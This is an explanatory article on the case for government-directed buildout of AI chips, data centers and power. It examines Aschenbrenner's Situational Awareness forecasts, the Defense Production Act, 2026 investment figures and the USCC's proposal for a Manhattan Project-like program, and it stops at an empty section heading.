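# Industrial mobilization for AI: the argument from short timelines to state-directed chips, data centers and power

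## What industrial mobilization for AI means

Industrial mobilization means deliberately and quickly redirecting a country's capital, factories, energy and labor to one national goal. The familiar examples come from war, such as the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. Some researchers, company executives and officials now argue that governments should push industry in a similar way to produce the chips, data centers and electricity that the next generations of AI will need.

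Their reason is a short timeline, meaning a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within about five years of the date of the forecast. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. Many people with short timelines also expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, to follow. If they are right, some power plants and factories would take longer to build than AGI takes to arrive, so somebody would have to start on them before anyone has seen AGI.

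### Chips, buildings and electricity

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. They often measure hardware in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A cluster is a group of AI chips linked fast enough to work together on one training run.

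In a data center, chips sit in racks alongside storage and networking equipment, and the building has a large cooling system and a heavy-duty electricity supply. An H100 chip alone draws 700 watts. Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, cites an estimate of about 1,400 watts per chip including cooling, networking and storage. For rough estimates he uses 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent, which leaves some room for more efficient chips. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 100 megawatts, which can be as much as 100,000 households use, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A million would need one gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use, and one gigawatt sustained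 for a full year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Aschenbrenner (2024) estimates that chips make up about half the cost of an AI cluster, with the rest going to the building, power, cooling, networking and maintenance. At his figure of about $25,000 per H100, the chips for a 100,000-chip cluster cost $2.5 billion, and the whole cluster costs around $5 billion. Google's spending follows a broadly similar pattern. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), a quarterly tally of technology companies' investment, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. The servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, compared with seven to 40 years for the data centers.

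These inputs are almost useless without one another. Chips in a hall without a grid connection earn nothing as they age, and a new power line to an empty field is no more useful. The input with the longest lead time (the time from ordering equipment or a plant to having it in service) therefore determines when a data center opens. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought a buyer might wait a year for chips and much longer for power, land, permits and construction. If those still generally take longer than chips, a government that sped up only chip production would not make data centers open any sooner.

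### The argument in five steps

Different advocates put the case for mobilization differently, but most versions reduce to this:

1. AGI may come within a few years.
2. Building it will take far more compute than anyone has now, or, once it exists, those with more compute will get far more out of it.
3. Whoever has the most compute at that point gains a lasting economic and military advantage.
4. Private builders, under present rules, will be too slow.
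5. So the state should act now.

The "or" in the claim about compute matters because AGI could turn out to need only a modest cluster. Compute would then no longer decide who gets to AGI first, but it would still decide how many copies of the system can work at once, and for how long. Aschenbrenner took roughly this view. He thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, and that having the most compute would probably still matter a great deal afterwards.

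Most of the disagreement is over particular steps in the argument, and people who share a timeline can still disagree about mobilization. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away will reject the first step. Someone who expects it by 2030 may still doubt that a lead in compute would last, given how fast rivals copy methods and how quickly chips go out of date. Others might argue that companies are already building about as fast as the supply of turbines and transformers allows, so public money would mostly bid up prices. Some people accept the claims about speed and advantage but reject the conclusion because they think a faster buildout leaves less time to make AGI safe.

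The step from "private builders will be too slow" to "the state should act" also depends on an unstated premise, that state action would speed up building at an acceptable cost. That premise concerns permits, factories and public administration, and a forecast about AI does not settle it.

Someone who gave each of the first four claims a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four together only about a 24% chance. An advocate can answer that this is enough to act on, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely, and a one-in-four chance of falling permanently behind a rival would justify a good deal of precaution. Whether 24% is enough depends heavily on the kind of state action proposed. It might easily justify a cheap measure but fall well short of justifying an expensive or coercive one.

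### From faster permits to ownership

The table runs from the weakest form of action to the strongest.

| Form of action | What the government does | Who or what bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster permits | Shortens or waives reviews of data centers, power plants and transmission lines | Neighbors and environmental safeguards |
| Public land | Leases or sells government sites to builders | Other uses of the land |
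| Loans and guarantees | Lends money, or promises to repay private lenders if the borrower cannot | Taxpayers, if the project fails |
| Purchase commitments | Promises to buy a factory's output before the factory exists | Taxpayers, if nobody needs the output |
| Priority orders | Obliges suppliers to fill chosen orders first | Customers further back in the queue |
| Ownership | Buys shares in a company, or builds and runs facilities itself | Taxpayers, who carry the investor's full risk |

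Faster permits leave private companies to decide what to build and where. The rows below that are state-directed buildout, meaning construction that the government steers through orders, money, land, guarantees or ownership. The measures are ranked by how far the government's judgment replaces that of owners and customers. The ranking is a little rough, partly because ownership ranges from a small shareholding with no say in the business to a national laboratory. A ranking by budget would be different, because a priority order costs the treasury almost nothing, while a large guarantee that goes bad could cost billions.

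The weaker measures depend on fewer of the five steps. Many people who never think about AGI want faster permits, because data centers, factories and electric cars all need more power. Moving a hospital's transformer order down the queue is much harder to justify without believing in both the short timeline and the lasting advantage. But someone can hold both beliefs without supporting the strongest measures in the table. On electricity, Aschenbrenner called the barriers to a US buildout "entirely self-made" and blamed permitting, utility regulation and climate commitments, so his complaint was mostly about the rules.

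### The Defense Production Act

In the United States, much of the legal power for the stronger measures comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. By 1953 Congress had let four of the law's seven parts, or titles, expire, including the powers to control wages and prices and to seize equipment from private industry. The remaining powers are narrower than the law's wartime reputation suggests, though presidents have interpreted them broadly. Uses have ranged from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

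Under Title I, a federal agency can put a priority rating on a contract or order, and the supplier must then fill that order ahead of unrated ones if it cannot meet every delivery date. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules sets two levels of rating. DO orders come before unrated orders, and DX orders come before both. The supplier must pass the rating down to its own suppliers. If a transformer factory received a rated order, it would put the same rating on its order for the steel it needed, and the steel mill would have to prioritize that order too. The law protects the factory from liability to customers whose orders it delays as a result.

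The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that five of the seven agencies it reviewed placed a total of over 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024 (*Defense Production Act*, 2025). The Defense Department, which routinely rates all its procurement contracts, placed 84% of them. The Energy Department placed about 412,000, all but four of them through its nuclear weapons agency. So up to 2024 the government had hardly any experience of using ratings to build civilian power supply, the use that matters most for AI.

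Ratings change who gets a transformer first, but they don't increase the supply of transformers or guarantee a delivery date. They also become less useful as more buyers hold them. GAO reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 10 companies with rated orders were trying to get the same scarce fabric for masks and ventilators, and several agencies had to start meeting to sort out the effects. If every large AI data center had a rating, their builders would again be competing with one another, and buyers without ratings would have to wait behind them. The penalty for refusing a rated order is also small, a $10,000 fine that hasn't changed since 1950.

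When ratings are not enough, Title I allows allocation orders, which directly control how scarce goods move through the civilian market. Agencies used only one from 2018 to 2024, for medical supplies during the pandemic.

Title III is the part that can add capacity. It lets the government make loans, guarantee private loans, buy goods, commit to future purchases, pay subsidies and install equipment in private factories. The president normally has to determine first that the spending is necessary to avert a shortfall, which Defense Department officials say takes six to 12 months. Section 303, which covers purchases and subsidies, also requires an act of Congress for anything above $50 million. Presidents can waive these requirements, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that they have done so fairly regularly. President Trump waived them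 in April 2026 in five determinations covering grid equipment, large energy projects and fossil fuels, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid and Fossil Fuels*.

The government has even used Section 303 to take an ownership stake in a company. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, a deal that positioned the department to become its largest shareholder. The statute does not explicitly list share purchases among its tools. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41-0 to approve a reform bill that would cap such stakes below 15% of a company and limit priority ratings to declared emergencies and disasters.

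The government could use the act for AI projects that fit its definition of national defense, which covers "programs for military and energy production or construction" and the protection of critical infrastructure. Power plants and grid equipment fit that wording fairly easily. The definition does not name commercial data centers, so a government that wanted to rate their orders would probably have to present them as military, energy or critical-infrastructure projects. Most of the act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, and let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The stopgap funding law became final in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

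### The scale at the end of 2026

Private companies are already investing without waiting for state direction. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. They raised their full-year spending plans as the year went on.

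| Company | Planned 2026 spending, as of January | As of October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175-185 billion | $195-205 billion |
| Meta | $115-135 billion | $135-145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720-740 billion |

Nearly all of this spending is private money. The agencies in GAO's review made about $3.2 billion in Title III investments over seven years, and these four companies now spend that much in about a day and a half. The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, puts 2026 spending at $957 billion and forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

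These totals overstate spending on AI because they cover everything the companies build. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and even that division does a lot besides AI. The 84% increase in a year is better evidence of AI spending than the totals are, since it is hard to think of anything else that would make four mature companies raise their investment that much.

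The same accounts show two problems that could slow private builders, late deliveries and tighter finances. Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it lacked money. But the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment, was about $62 billion over the previous 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. Loans and guarantees would help with tighter finances but do little about late deliveries.

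Data centers' electricity use is growing fast, though more slowly than spending. They used 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh consumed worldwide, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. W.Media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reported that data center demand had risen 17% in a year, while overall electricity demand had risen 3%.

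The agency has raised its projection for 2030 from 945 TWh in its April 2025 report to 950 TWh in the 2026 analysis. In November 2026 it projected 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Even the 950 TWh projection implies about 465 TWh of extra demand within five years, equal to the output of some 53 large nuclear reactors running continuously.

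## The argument from a short timeline to power plants

Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the argument most fully in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays he published in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI dismissed him. Its chapter on the trillion-dollar cluster uses a forecast about AI to estimate how many gas wells the United States would have to drill, which makes the argument unusually easy to check.

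### From a trend in compute to 100 gigawatts

In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner adds up three sources of progress. The compute behind leading models has grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly tenfold every two years. Better algorithms, which get a better model out of the same compute, add about as much again. The third source, which he calls "unhobbling", consists of changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or more time to reason.

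He expects compute and algorithms together to deliver roughly a 100,000-fold gain in the four years to the end of 2027. By his estimate, that is about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, which he compares to a preschooler, and GPT-4 of 2023, which he compares to a smart high-schooler. He argues that another jump that large makes AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He also gives reasons it might not happen, such as a shortage of training data.

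Of the three, only the growth in physical compute requires new power plants. Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and continues the trend to 2030. He separately projects that total AI investment worldwide will grow more slowly, roughly doubling each year.

| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Its cost | Its power | World AI investment | World AI power use, relative to US generation |
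| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 1-2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

A single 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 TWh, just over a fifth of the about 4,250 TWh the United States generates annually. In the last column, Aschenbrenner uses US generation only as a yardstick for AI's electricity use worldwide, and he expects some of that use to be in other countries.

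The weakest assumption here is probably the constant 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent. At 2024 prices, 100 million H100-equivalents would cost about $5 trillion, including buildings and equipment. Aschenbrenner reduces this to about $1 trillion by assuming that each dollar buys roughly 35% more compute every year. He assumes far less improvement in energy efficiency, from about 1,400 watts per H100-equivalent in 2024 to 1,000. Berg and Ho's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), instead assumes that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. It estimates that a cluster of 27 million H100-equivalents in 2027 would need 7.4 GW, while Aschenbrenner's rule gives 27 GW. At the same ratio, his cluster of 100 million would need about 27 GW instead of 100 GW.

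Aschenbrenner writes that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, he would expect companies to use just as much power and get more compute for it. He may well be right, but then 100 GW is an estimate of how much power companies would want to buy, and a government can't treat it as the amount that a given level of AI requires.

### Why power comes before chips

Aschenbrenner thinks power is probably the biggest limit on supply. When he wrote, the United States had little spare generating capacity, and long-term contracts tied up much of the rest. Total generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. Utilities had recently raised their five-year growth forecast from 2.6% to 4.7%, but a single 100 GW cluster would need about 20% more generation within six years.

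Chips looked easier to supply than electricity. AI chips took up less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, so AI could grow for some years by taking capacity from other products. One full year of TSMC's advanced output would be about enough for the trillion-dollar cluster. Aschenbrenner suggests that electricity would run short first because data centers run their chips near full power around the clock, while phones, which account for close to half of the demand for advanced chips, leave theirs idle most of the time. Switching a factory from phone chips to AI chips therefore greatly increases electricity use without increasing the number of chips made.

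This ranking holds for only a few years, even on his own numbers. He projects that AI will need all of TSMC's 2024 advanced capacity by about 2028, and four times that by 2030. TSMC would have to build dozens of factories at around $20 billion each, and the total cost, including memory and packaging, could exceed $1 trillion. He also notes that two specialized inputs, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor, were already holding back AI chip production in 2024.

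Berg and Ho conclude that with government backing, power would not be a tighter limit than chips for a while. Developers had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas capacity for 2027, more than the 7.4 GW that their hypothetical national project would need. They put the cost of the generating capacity at about $8 billion, compared with about $230 billion a year for computing hardware. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that money isn't what keeps builders from getting power. But the project would get its electricity largely by using priority orders under the Defense Production Act to claim plants that others had planned. Many of those plants were meant for data centers anyway, so the project would take some of its power from other AI companies.

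### The gas calculation

Aschenbrenner proposes using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. He writes that this gas could run just under 150 GW of ordinary generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to drive a second, steam turbine. A footnote gives another conversion rate, 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot, which works out to 195 GW. He says a 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, each producing around 10 million cubic feet a day.

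These figures are inconsistent. The table shows how many wells each conversion rate implies, and how long 40 drilling rigs would take to drill them at his rate of three wells per rig per month.

| Conversion rate | Gas for 100 GW, billion cubic feet a day | New wells | Months of drilling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary generators | 24 | 2,400 | 20 |
| 0.13 kWh per cubic foot | 18.5 | 1,850 | 15 |
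| Combined-cycle plants | 14.4 | 1,440 | 12 |
| Aschenbrenner's well count | 12 | 1,200 | 10 |

Generating 100 GW from 1,200 wells would require plants that turn about two-thirds of the gas's energy into electricity, which is more than the best gas plants do. Aschenbrenner also underestimates the drilling needed to keep production up. He says two new wells a month, which one rig could drill, would replace the depleted reserves. But if each well produces 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime, as he assumes, two wells a month would sustain only about 10 GW. A 100 GW cluster would need around 22 new wells a month, which would take seven or eight rigs.

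Neither mistake weakens Aschenbrenner's conclusion much. With combined-cycle plants, drilling would take a year instead of ten months, which is still less than the roughly two years he allows for building the plants. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs working as recently as 2019, twice the number when he wrote, so adding 40 would only restore the 2019 level. He says the 10 GW cluster of 2028 would use "a few percent" of US gas production. That looks about right, since 10 GW needs 1.4 to 2.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day and US shale fields alone produced about 70 billion a day in 2020.

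Aschenbrenner acknowledges that turbines are the main difficulty. He thought 100 GW of gas plants was "doable" for about $100 billion. Lead times for the largest turbines have since reached six years, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach 2026), a review of how accurate his essay's forecasts have been.

### From "self-made" barriers to federal override

Aschenbrenner seems to go too far in calling the barriers "entirely self-made". The turbine shortage comes from limited factory capacity, and no change to permitting rules would end it quickly. His complaint is stronger for projects that rules do delay, some of which he says take a decade or more instead of a few years.

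He asks the federal government to:

- exempt projects from the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they approve a project
- take charge of permits for transmission lines, and fix how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates them
- override utility regulation
- use its own powers to open up land and rights of way

He also wants the country to set aside climate commitments that stand in the way of gas. Some of these are voluntary pledges by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which the companies could drop without a change in law. Aschenbrenner says he would prefer clean energy, and that if the country rules out gas, broad deregulation would at least make large solar, battery, geothermal and small nuclear projects possible. Dubach therefore isn't quite right to describe him as arguing that gas was the only way to power the largest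 cluster.

He thinks national security justifies all this. If American companies can't get power at home, he expects them to build in the Middle East, where governments were already offering it. He worries that spies could more easily steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, if they had physical access to the hardware. A host government could also seize the data center, or threaten to do so to extract concessions. He worries much less about chip factories abroad. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits there, and putting the AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there. He would therefore prioritize building data centers in the United States and rely more on Japan and South Korea for new chip factories.

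This is mainly an argument about location, and Aschenbrenner accepts sites in close democratic allies as well as at home. If keeping clusters out of the Gulf were the only goal, the US government could refuse to let the chips go there. His case for gas plants and federal override also needs the claim that the United States can't risk building more slowly, which depends on how close China is. The US government has not treated Gulf sites as unacceptable. Dubach reports that in November 2025 the government authorized the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and that a data center planned to reach 5 GW was under construction in the Emirates.

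*The AI guys meet national security*, written the week after the essay came out, objected that building on this scale would inevitably involve politics, since it would need permits and environmental approval and would raise antitrust concerns. The critic thinks Aschenbrenner assumes that AI's promise will become so obvious by about 2027 that the usual rules of American politics stop applying. I think the objection is right about the word "self-made". Congress can repeal a rule it made, but the rule usually protects people who will resist the repeal. The objection doesn't show that the rules are worth keeping, though, and some of them probably aren't if the national security claim is correct.

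In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the government to go far beyond deregulation. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 it will be running some form of AGI project, and that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thinks whoever leads the project will have to put the economy on a "wartime footing" to produce hundreds of millions of AI chips. He calls his main claim descriptive, since he expects this to happen whether or not people like it, but he adds that if it is inevitable, an earlier start seems better. His reasons for government control are mostly espionage, safety and who should command such a powerful technology, rather than electricity supply.

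### How much of the buildout AGI would need

Aschenbrenner thinks AGI probably needs a cluster costing $100 billion or less. At his 2024 costs, $100 billion would buy about 2 million H100-equivalents, which need 2 GW. With four years of his assumed price improvements, it would buy between 6 and 7 million. His trend has a cluster costing $100 billion or more using 10 GW in 2028. So on his numbers AGI probably needs between 2 and 10 GW, at most a tenth of the 100 GW cluster he projects for 2030. His forecast of AGI by 2027 assumes a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, or possibly $100 billion, and doesn't rely on the 100 GW cluster.

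He gives two other reasons for building the larger cluster. One is that AGI may be harder than he expects. In an addendum to the first chapter, he argues that this decade's growth can't continue for long, because a trillion-dollar cluster is already close to the most that companies or countries can afford. AGI might be a long way off if the current surge doesn't produce it within five to ten years, which is a reason to push the surge as far as it will go. But this reason applies only if the clusters of 2027 and 2028 have failed to produce AGI. In that case the short timeline was wrong, rivals have probably failed too, and emergency measures would be harder to defend.

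The other reason is that compute would still matter after AGI, both for developing superintelligence and for running many copies of the systems. This is the better argument for 100 GW because it doesn't depend on AGI being hard, but it also allows more time. If plants take two years to build, as Aschenbrenner says, the government could wait for the results of the 10 GW cluster in 2028 and still have 100 GW running around 2030. If turbines alone take six years, waiting until 2028 would delay the plants to the mid-2030s, but even an order placed at the end of 2026 would miss 2030. His optimism about construction times therefore weakens his case for starting before anyone has seen AGI.

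Permitting reform costs little if AGI never comes, and it could take years to pass Congress and survive the courts. The uncertainty about cluster size is therefore a better argument against buying 100 GW of turbines now than against reforming permitting now.

He makes his other concession in a footnote, where he calls it a "key uncertainty" whether companies could spread a training run over many places and says that with 100 locations the power problem would be "a lot easier". A 100 GW cluster would become 100 sites of 1 GW each, and a 10 GW cluster 100 sites of 100 MW. Builders could use spare grid capacity wherever it existed and would need fewer huge transmission lines. Total electricity use would stay the same, so the country would still need the gas and most of the turbines.

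Spreading training across several sites would weaken the case for overriding utility rules and seizing rights of way, because builders could avoid the most difficult places. It would also make sites in allied countries easier to use. But every additional site needs guarding against theft, which worries Aschenbrenner a great deal. Running finished models should be easier to spread out than training them, and he expects this to use a strong majority of AI chips. Much of the total demand in his table could therefore probably be spread out even if training has to stay in one place.

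### How the 2026 forecasts turned out

Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 are the first big test of his projections. His forecast of about $500 billion in AI investment worldwide has come true and, if anything, was too low. TrendForce counts $957 billion in spending by nine large companies. Nearly half of that would have to be unrelated to AI for AI investment to fall short of his forecast, even before adding smaller companies' spending.

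The forecast that AI would use the equivalent of 5% of US generation, or about 212 TWh, looks roughly right. Data centers used 485 TWh in total in 2025, up 17% from 2024. If their use grew by 17% again in 2026, it would have risen by about 150 TWh over the two years. If all of that growth came from AI, and AI was already using 1 to 2% of US generation in 2024, as Aschenbrenner's own estimate has it, AI would now use between 195 and 240 TWh. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since some of the growth must have come from other uses.

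His forecast of a 1 GW cluster is harder to judge. I'd call it likely but unproven. Companies have planned sites that large. In mid-2025 Berg and Ho put planned capacity at 3.4 GW in Abilene, Texas, and 4.5 GW in Homer City, Pennsylvania. Dubach adds Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana, at 7.5 GW. But companies often build such sites in phases, and a site with a gigawatt of power may not have a gigawatt of chips linked for one training run.

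The revenue forecast is the least certain of the four. Aschenbrenner thought that a company like Google or Microsoft might plausibly reach $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. He assumed that a large company's AI sales could grow as fast as OpenAI's revenue, which had been doubling every six months. He also suggested that a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers might pay $100 a month for AI, which would bring in $140 billion a year. Google and Microsoft sell AI as part of search, office software and cloud contracts, so whether either has reached $100 billion depends heavily on which sales one counts. The 70% fall in the four largest builders' free cash flow shows that their income isn't keeping up with their investment. Aschenbrenner expected this and thought that investors would tolerate it as long as each round of spending paid off.

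These results deserve some credit, because few people in mid-2024 were forecasting $500 billion of AI investment for 2026. Dubach checked a wider set of predictions up to May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or had good support. For example, the best score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from about 60% to 94%. Dubach also thinks that anyone who read specialist chip analysis and investor presentations could have worked out most of these predictions, and that the new contribution was to connect them in a dated story.

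The political predictions have done much worse. Aschenbrenner presents a government AI project as inevitable, but by May 2026 the leading AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had loosened export controls that he expected it to tighten. His deadline for the project runs to 2028, so he could still be right. His advice could also be sound even if the government ignores it.

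The success of the investment forecast is also a problem for the case for mobilization. Private companies spent more than he predicted and ordered gas plants without Congress appropriating trillions or the labs merging, so private builders were fast enough at the scale of 2026. Meeting the demand he projects for 2030 would be harder, because he has AI's electricity use rising twentyfold from 2026, to 4,250 TWh. The IEA's latest projection for all the world's data centers in 2030 is 1,000 TWh, less than a quarter of that. Being right about 2026 is only weak evidence for his 2030 figure, which accounts for most of the power plants he wants.

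### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in these predictions. He founded an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, in 2024, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* noted when the essay appeared that he was not a disinterested party. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he has put almost all of his own wealth into the fund. Its largest disclosed holding in early 2026 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity, and it previously held large positions in the power producers Vistra and Constellation.

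The fund had earlier bet more on memory chips than on power. At the end of June, 56% of its disclosed value was in two memory-chip makers, SanDisk and Micron, and 9% was in Bloom, according to the filing listed on SentiSense's *Situational Awareness* page. In July a fall in AI stocks led banks to demand more collateral for the fund's borrowing, and the fund had to sell much or all of its public share portfolio to Citadel, another investment firm. It resumed trading public shares in September. By the end of that month it held about $11 million of shares in Fermi, a developer of power and data center sites, and options on Bloom, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

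His financial stake is a good reason to check his numbers, but it doesn't show whether they are right. The gas calculation contains errors, but correcting them barely changes the result. He may also have bought the shares because he believed the argument. Having nearly all his wealth at stake is some evidence that he is sincere, though sincere people are often wrong.

It is also not obvious that his policy requests would make the fund richer. Owners of existing power plants earn more when electricity is scarce, and easier permits would bring them new competitors. Bloom's fuel cells are most attractive to customers who face a long wait for a grid connection. The fund has a clearer interest in the broader claim that AI companies will keep buying enormous amounts of hardware and power. I would therefore discount his judgment most where readers have to take his word for something, such as the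 San Francisco gossip he lists among his sources.

The fund's results are also weak evidence for or against the argument. The Decoder reported that it had gained 439% in the first half of 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that it then lost 67% in July, which left it up about 80% for the year. Swings that large mostly reflect borrowing and timing, and a fund can lose heavily in a month even if its forecast about 2030 later proves correct.

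## Proposals for a government-led project

Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would end up running an AGI project, but in the meantime he mostly asked for deregulation. Five months after his essay, a commission that advises Congress called for such a project.

In a government-led project, the government organizes the work itself instead of only helping private builders. In some versions it also combines the companies' chips under one management. Suppose five companies each own a fifth of a country's AI chips. Each can attempt a training run at most a fifth as large as the country could manage with all the chips together. The companies also repeat one another's experiments, and foreign spies have five targets to choose from. Someone who expects AGI within a few years, and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first, may decide that these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of competition.

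### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to monitor how economic ties with China affect national security. All 12 members approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* and named ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The first of the ten is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

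USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, which makes it hard for them to commit to longer contracts. The list also recommends that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority rating.

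These actions are milder than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. The Commission asked for purchase commitments and priority orders, but it did not ask Congress to merge companies, buy them or make their work secret. It named no budget, deadline or lead agency, so the wording would fit anything from a modest contracting program to one costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

The goal is unclear too. The Commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That second standard is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the usual sense. Getting from the first to the second might take years of work and a great deal of hardware, so Congress couldn't tell from this definition when the program had succeeded.

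### What the Commission left unargued

The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues that AI matters and that whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, will "tip the balance of power". It describes heavy Chinese investment, including more than $150 billion of state-led spending on semiconductors since 2014. But it finds the United States ahead in most of what AI requires. It cites an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and a remark by Alibaba's chairman that Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind.

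All this is a reason to protect a lead, but the case for a crash program depends on three claims that none of it establishes: that AGI is near, that American companies were building too slowly, and that federal contracts would speed them up.

Parts of the chapter count against the recommendation. The Commission judged that national security uses probably need only "a fraction" of the AI infrastructure that the commercial market needs. If so, the armed forces could buy what they need without a DX rating for the whole industry. The military uses the chapter describes are also mostly narrow. Among 119 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020, the largest groups were for autonomous vehicles (38%) and for intelligence and surveillance (17%). The Commission doesn't argue that AGI would matter far more than better drones, though that may be true. It also criticizes China's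 state-directed innovation as inefficient, quoting researchers who found that most of China's public-private investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions", but it doesn't explain why an American program would do better.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, complained about the missing argument that same week in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report, which runs to nearly 800 pages. He suspected that some of its authors had inserted the recommendation as a trial balloon. Part of his evidence was the odd phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds", though the Commission's published list has "surpass" instead of "usurp". The missing argument is much better evidence for his suspicion. A freelance journalist made a similar criticism in The Obsolete Newsletter, calling the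 Commission's evidence "threadbare".

Ball thought the DX rating could put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells, the chips already in cloud companies' data centers, AI models and electrical transformers. He called this close to command-and-control power over the economy, but noted that it wouldn't let the government seize private assets.

He also listed practical questions that the Commission hadn't asked:

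- Who would lead the program, and would the top AI companies have to merge?
- The companies have different technical approaches, so who would choose between them?
- Could their many foreign employees work on it?
- Would the military release AGI to the public or keep it?
- Would the government go on pursuing antitrust cases against the companies it was relying on?

Ball doubted that a centrally directed race would favor the United States, since China might find it easier to gather power and chips in one place. He also doubted that AGI would need $100 billion data centers. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint, and he pointed to OpenAI's o1, which used more computing when answering questions instead of in training. His doubt about data centers looks weak now that companies have chosen to spend so much on them. But their spending also makes it harder for advocates to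 answer his question about what value the government would add.

### A consortium run by industry

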